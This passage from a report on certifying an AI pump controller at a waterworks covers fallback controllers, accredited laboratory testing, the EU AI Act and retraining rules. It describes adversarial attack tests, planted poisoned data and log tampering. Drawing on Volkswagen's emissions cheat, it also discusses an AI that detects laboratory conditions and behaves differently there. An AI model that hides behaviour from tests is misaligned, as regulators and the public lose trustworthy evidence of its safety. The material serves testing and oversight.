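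Forced handovers do more damage when the fallback is much worse than the AI, such as when a few people have to take over a task that normally runs automatically. In those cases, a regulator could require two independent signs of trouble before control passes to the fallback. This makes it harder for an attacker to force a handover but delays the response to a real fault, so it suits services that can tolerate a few minutes of bad decisions.

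### Untested backups and lost skills

NATS had given its backup a separate power supply, data feed and equipment room, but both systems ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This setup protected mainly against equipment failure and did not help with a flight plan that neither system could process. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared design faults are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the risk. A level controller is a good fallback for the pump AI partly because it works differently.

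The repair at NATS was slow for reasons that a drill might have revealed. Nobody could do the restart remotely, and the engineer on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site. The restarts failed because the faulty flight plan was still first in the queue, and the system sent it again each time. NATS contacted the manufacturer only after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The pump plant limits a loss of automatic control to two hours, so its plan should have staff reach the vendor by phone within 30 minutes if both controllers fail.

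An operator also has to test the fallback often, because a rarely used controller can be broken for months before anyone notices. Suppose a hidden fault disables it once in five years on average. With one test a year, the fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the fallback is unavailable roughly 10% of the time. To get this down to the 0.1% assumed in the uptime calculation, the operator has to test it about twice a week. The 105 needless handovers a year from a strict bounds checker occur about as often and can replace many of these tests. Because they come at irregular intervals, the operator should add a planned handover whenever four days have passed without one.

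People also lose practice. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses. NATS had terminals for manual entry at its second control centre, but nobody there was trained to enter a complete flight plan. NATS estimated that enough extra staff to replace 80% of the automatic capacity would have cost £10.75 million a year. The extra staff would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years and they prevented all of its cost. The review panel accepted that hiring them was not justified, partly because so much typing would introduce errors.

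Manual control takes much less effort at a waterworks, where one person can set the pump speed. Each shift could run the pumps by hand for two hours every three months, including some busy mornings, with the fallback ready to take over. The inspector would record how long the staff took to take control and whether the level stayed above 0.85 metres. If a shift fails this drill, the AI can keep running while the staff retrain, because the fallback still works. If the fallback is also out for repair, the plant should have someone on site who has passed the drill.

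## How accredited laboratories would verify the requirements

The pump AI's vendor and the water company both want the AI approved, so a regulator cannot rely on their test results alone. Few regulators have the staff to run the tests themselves for hundreds of plants. Other industries use outside laboratories, and a separate body checks that the laboratories are competent.

### From accreditation body to certificate

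Most countries have one national accreditation body, which confirms that laboratories are competent to run specific tests. The table shows how the work would be divided for the pump plant's attack test.

| Body | Standard it follows | Its part in the attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Confirms that the laboratory can run gradient attacks competently |
| Laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Runs the attacks and reports the damage they do |
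| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Compares the report with the pass mark and grants or refuses a certificate |
| Regulator | National law | Sets the pass mark and decides whether the AI may run the pumps |

ISO/IEC 17025 covers a laboratory's staff, equipment, test methods and calculation of measurement uncertainty. Accreditation applies only to the tests listed in the laboratory's scope. *Testing Laboratories*, a page from the South Korean accreditation body KOLAS, states that accredited reports must stay within that scope. A laboratory accredited only to test pump motors therefore cannot issue an accredited report on a gradient attack. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the people who evaluate a product may not also decide whether to certify it.

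Accreditation bodies recognise each other's work, so test reports are more readily accepted abroad, according to the page *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* from IAS, a US accreditor. The two international associations behind this system merged on 1 January 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation (Singapore Accreditation Council, 2026). A small country without an AI laboratory could therefore use a foreign one, but it would still have to set its own limits.

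### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not require an outside laboratory to assess AI systems used in infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk infrastructure systems use "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a member state).

The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, divides internal control into three steps. The provider checks its quality management system, assesses the AI against the Act's requirements using its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and later monitoring match that documentation. Since Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, the provider can choose the target, run the test and declare that the AI has passed.

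The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps self-assessment. It amends only the paragraph of Article 43 on AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A new annex lists the types of AI that notified bodies can apply to assess, which include regulated products and biometric systems but not infrastructure.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, thinks designations under the Act may not start until early 2027, so capacity will probably be short for some time.

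The amendments strengthen the case that the Act covers the pump AI. Under them, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation. The Commission's draft guidelines had emphasised the system's purpose instead. Even if the Act covers the pump AI, the vendor would still assess its own compliance.

The Act may stop a member state from requiring laboratory tests, because its first recital says the Act prevents national restrictions on AI unless it explicitly authorises them. The state could try to base the tests on the EU directive on critical entities, which allows stricter national rules. It is unclear how a court would settle a conflict between the Act and the directive.

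### Who offers accredited AI testing

No laboratory seems to offer accredited tests for an AI like the one at the pump plant. Most of the accreditations announced in 2025 and 2026 cover something else.

Several certifiers are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A vendor can be certified to this standard without anyone having measured how often its AI fails. Intertek (2025) announced its accreditation from the Australian and New Zealand body in July 2025. BSI (2025) announced accreditations from the UK and the Netherlands that November, and UKAS, the British accreditor, calls BSI's accreditation the first in this field.

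Singapore has come closer to testing the AI itself. In October 2026, it announced its first five accredited AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that each firm is accredited only for specific kinds of test. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the scheme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so it would not cover a small pump model. The foundation accredits the firms itself, charges them no fee and requires them to apply for renewal after 12 months.

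In June 2026, the US accreditor ANAB accredited a laboratory run by the chip company NVIDIA to inspect the safety of robots and other physical AI. ANAB (2026) describes this as its first accredited inspection programme for such systems. The accreditation is under ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies. The laboratory serves companies that build with NVIDIA's own safety platform, so it may know the technology very well, but a regulator would have to ask how freely it can fail its parent company's customers.

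NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) announces an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in Poland. Despite the facility's name, the accreditation covers security tests of internet-connected consumer products, not AI. In South Korea, a telecommunications association has tested the security of AI models since July 2025, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025), but the announcement does not mention accreditation.

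Laboratories at least have a common method to start from. According to ETRI, the Korean institute that led the work, a new international standard on testing AI includes tests with adversarial inputs and tests for declining performance. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* says accredited laboratories are expected to use it. A regulator could begin by asking its accreditation body to add the pump plant's tests to the scope of an existing cybersecurity or control-equipment laboratory.

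### One assessment of the pump AI

The laboratory receives the signed model file, including its weights and settings, in a form that lets it calculate gradients. It also receives the bounds checker, the plant simulator, the training data and the logs of the three-year parallel run. The operator lends the laboratory a spare set of controllers and a pump drive.

According to AESIA, the AI Act lets a notified body see the training data when it needs to, but gives it access to the model's parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. Trying those other means first would delay the attack test, so a national rule should grant access to the parameters from the start, if necessary at the operator's premises on a computer with no outside connection.

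In the first test, **replay**, the laboratory compares the model's hash with the one in the logs and reruns 1,000 randomly chosen decisions. If any command differs from the logged one, the three years of records may come from a different model, and the assessment stops until the vendor explains the difference.

The laboratory then uses its own program to search all of the roughly 315,000 decisions for unsafe commands. Before the search, a colleague hides 59 known unsafe commands (the same number as there are sets in the poisoning test) among the decisions, and the program has to find them all.

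**Simulation** covers conditions that the three years may have missed, such as a hard freeze. The laboratory must also test the simulator itself by entering recorded pump speeds and demand and comparing the calculated water level with the real one. At an average flow of 240 cubic metres an hour, a 1% error in the flow puts the calculated level off by 3 centimetres after six hours and 84 centimetres after a week, so the laboratory should restart the simulation from a measured level every six hours.

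**The attack tests** use the budget and pass mark that the regulator has already set. The automatic search can run overnight, while the expert needs the full ten days. The laboratory also attacks the fallback controller, and reports any successful attack to the operator and regulator in confidence.

For **the data-separation checks**, the laboratory first searches for hours of readings that appear in both the training and test data. It plants its 59 sets of false readings to see whether the operator's checks find them. It also tries to load a model with only one of the two required signatures and to send a command from the training server to the pumps, both of which should fail.

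The tester tampers with a copy of the log, first changing one pump speed, then deleting an entry, and then rewriting a whole afternoon with correctly recalculated hashes. Checking the copy against the witnesses' tree heads should expose all three changes. The laboratory also measures how far back the tester can rewrite the newest entries undetected, and the AI fails if the tester can go back more than an hour.

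**The forced handover** uses the borrowed controllers and pump drive, connected to a simulated reservoir. During a simulated morning peak, the tester stops the AI, freezes its level reading and delays its commands. Each fault should make the fallback take over. The tester also sends both controllers the same malformed reading, because one bad flight plan disabled both of NATS's systems. In the hardest trial, the pumps have already stopped when the reading reaches 0.85 metres. The water must then fall no more than 25 centimetres before the pumps catch up with demand.

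### What only field records can show

Some of the plant's requirements concern events that are too rare, or too dependent on the site, for a laboratory to measure in advance.

| Claim | What the laboratory can measure before deployment | What needs field records |
|---|---|---|
| At most one unsafe command a year | Unsafe commands in the parallel run and simulator | Confirmed episodes each year |
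| 99.99% uptime of automatic control | Time to detect a fault and hand over | Downtime over five years |
| No successful attack within 1.5 times the budget | The result of the search | Whether the plant's checks still enforce the budget |
| The switch fails at most once in 100 demands | 300 operations on a test bench | Regular tests in the reservoir, with its ice and silt |
| Witnesses receive tree heads on time | Behaviour when a link fails | The witnesses' times of receipt |

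The parallel run can measure the AI's own uptime, but it can easily miss a fault that disables both controllers. If such a fault occurs once every five years on average, there is a 55% chance that none will occur during a three-year run.

The certificate should therefore cover only what the laboratory measured, and the regulator's approval should also depend on yearly field records. According to AESIA, makers of certified medical devices face annual audits, unannounced visits and recertification every five years. The same schedule would suit the pump plant because its uptime is also assessed over five years.

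### Measurement uncertainty and borderline results

Suppose the laboratory measures a 24-centimetre fall in the water level during the forced handover, where the limit is 25. The laboratory reports an uncertainty of ±2 centimetres at 95% confidence, because its conversion of pump speed into flow is not exact. The plant may therefore have exceeded the limit, since the true fall could be 26 centimetres.

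Under a simple rule, the plant passes if the measured value is within the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a measured 24 has about a 16% chance of hiding a breach, and a measured 25 has a 50% chance. A stricter rule adds the uncertainty to the result first:

measured value + uncertainty ≤ limit.

The plant then needs a measured fall of 23 centimetres or less to pass, which keeps the chance of an undetected breach to at most about 2%. However, some plants that meet the requirement would fail the test, including about half of those with a true fall of 23 centimetres.

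For a limit that protects the water supply, the stricter rule is worth that drawback. A result between 23 and 25 centimetres should count as "not yet passed", and the operator could pay for a more precise measurement. If a better flow meter reduced the uncertainty to ±1 centimetre and the result was still 24, the plant would pass. The operator should not be allowed to repeat the same measurement until it gets a lower figure. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory and its customer to agree on the pass rule beforehand unless the specification already contains one. A regulator should write the rule into the specification, or vendors will look for the laboratory with the most lenient rule.

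The error-rate test needs no such margin because its 95% confidence level already allows for chance. The attack test has no meaningful uncertainty range because nobody knows which attacks the search missed, so its factor of 1.5 provides the margin instead.

**Comparison trials** show whether different laboratories would reach the same verdict. An organiser sends them the same equipment and compares their results with a reference value. If one laboratory measures a fall of 24 ± 2 centimetres and the reference is 20 ± 2, the usual score is

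(24 − 20) ÷ √(2² + 2²) ≈ 1.4.

A score above 1 means that the stated uncertainties are unlikely to explain the difference, so the laboratory has to find its mistake.

Attack tests need a different kind of trial, because the most important difference between laboratories is which weaknesses they miss. The organiser could send each laboratory several pump models with 20 hidden weaknesses in total. If one laboratory finds 19 and another finds 12, a report of "no successful attack" from the second is much weaker evidence that a model is robust. The trial should use new weaknesses each year, since old ones will become known.

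### What a certificate covers after retraining

A certificate for the pump AI should include the hash of the model file and settings that the laboratory tested. A retrained model has a different hash, so the certificate would not cover it. Singapore's scheme has a similar limit, since AI Verify Foundation warns that an assessment does not cover later changes.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. It exempts AI that keeps learning in use if the provider planned and assessed the changes in advance. A vendor might describe six-monthly retraining in its original documents and claim that exemption. The claim would be weak, because the pump AI does not learn while it runs. A national rule can prevent the argument by listing the changes that need a retest.

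| Change | What the laboratory repeats |
|---|---|
| New electricity prices within the tested range | Nothing; the operator logs the change |
| Security patch that leaves the model and checker untouched | The operator replays 1,000 decisions and forces one handover before use; the laboratory reviews the records within 30 days |
| Retrained model with the same inputs and structure | Error-rate test in the simulator, attack tests and data-separation checks |
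| New housing or other lasting change in demand | Calculation of the limits, then the error-rate and attack tests |
| New sensor, input, model structure or operating system | Full assessment |
| Wider checker limits or more authority for the AI | Full assessment and a new approval from the regulator |

The list is organised by what has changed, because a vendor's label of "minor" is a poor guide to an update's effect. Retraining may change every parameter while the software around the model stays the same. Security patches get a faster route because a delay leaves a known vulnerability open. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft of prEN 18282 has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for security tests, but the clause is less than a page long and is unlikely to cover such cases in detail.

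### The queue for cryptographic modules

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules that have passed a government validation programme. Accredited laboratories test each module. Reviewers from NIST and its Canadian partner then check the laboratory's report, and this review has become a bottleneck.

The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used free encryption library, submitted its version 3.0 module in September 2021 and received the certificate in August 2022. By then the project had published five newer versions. Waits later grew to well over a year, and in 2024 NIST introduced interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, to shorten the queue.

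A similar queue could form for pump models. If 500 waterworks each submitted two versions a year and the certifier could review 800, the backlog after two years would be 400 versions. Clearing it would take six months, so a waterworks would have its next version ready by the time the certifier approved the previous one.

A regulator could give the certifier 30 days to review a retrained version of a certified AI. If the certifier missed the deadline, the retrained version would get a provisional certificate, provided it had passed every laboratory test. The drawback is that this version could be running the pumps before a reviewer found a mistake in the laboratory's report. A new AI should not get a provisional certificate, because the town can keep using its conventional controller while it waits.

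### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. On the road, it turned down the emission controls. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at 5 to 35 times the US limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

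Laboratories should compare the AI's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in use. At the pump plant, an inspector can take logged decisions from an ordinary week and rerun them in the laboratory without warning. If the AI's software detects the laboratory from its clock or network, the commands will differ from those in the log. Replay will not catch a model that recognises a test from its inputs, because the replayed inputs are the same as those in use. The laboratory should therefore mix real readings with simulated ones and check whether the AI behaves differently on each.

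Field tests are less precise than laboratory tests, so they can require looser limits. When the EU added road tests for new car models in 2017, it first allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, to give manufacturers time to adapt. It later allowed 1.43 times the limit, to account for the uncertainty of portable instruments. A regulator that checks the pump AI in the field may also have to accept a wider margin, for example because the plant's flow meters are less accurate than the laboratory's.

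### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA allows aircraft manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure in this work.

During development, Boeing increased how far a flight-control program called MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA engineers certifying the aircraft did not know about the change. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false sensor readings contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

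For the pump AI, the regulator should choose the laboratory and pay it from a levy on operators, so that a laboratory does not lose business by failing a vendor. The regulator should also decide for itself how much harm a failure could do and whether the AI may have more authority. Any change to either should go directly to the regulator.

Doing all the work in-house would be much more expensive. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the US Senate that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Keeping only those two decisions in-house would take far fewer people, but the regulator would still need engineers who understand the plant well enough to disagree with the vendor.

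### Fees, scarce experts and secret tests

Smaller utilities have good reason to worry about assessment fees. Suppose a full assessment takes 60 working days at $1,500 a day, or $90,000. K-water's programme saves an average of about $158,000 a year per plant, so two full assessments a year would cost more than the AI saves. If a retest after retraining takes 20 days, two retests a year would cost $60,000, or 38% of the saving. A small waterworks would save less than K-water's average plant and might reasonably decide to keep its conventional controller.

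Vendors can reduce the cost of testing by using the same checker, log and fallback interface in many towns, because a laboratory then has to test those parts only once. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must charge small companies lower fees, according to AESIA, and a national levy could lower fees for small towns too. But the tests would still take as many days, so larger operators or taxpayers would have to cover the difference.

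Finding enough experts may be harder than funding the tests. Two retests a year at 500 plants, each with a ten-day expert search, require 10,000 expert days, or about 50 people working 200 days each. With so few firms accredited to test any kind of AI, a regulator could not start with all 500 plants. It could begin with those that serve the most people and let the others use AI only for advice until there are enough testers. Dropping the expert search would speed up testing but remove the part most likely to find a new attack. Even well-established schemes are slow. AESIA reports that medical-device assessments in Spain have typically taken 6 to 12 months, and recently up to 18.

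Vendors may also object to secret test sets, because they cannot correct mistakes in a test they have never seen. If the laboratory's simulator wrongly assumes that a pump takes an hour to start, a good AI could fail. But a vendor that has the test in advance can train its model to pass it. The laboratory could publish its method and a hash of the test set beforehand, to prove that it did not change the set later, and then show the vendor the cases that its AI failed. The vendor could appeal to a second laboratory, and the first would replace every case it had disclosed. New heatwaves and freezes are rare, so many of the replacements would have to come from the simulator, which makes its accuracy more important.
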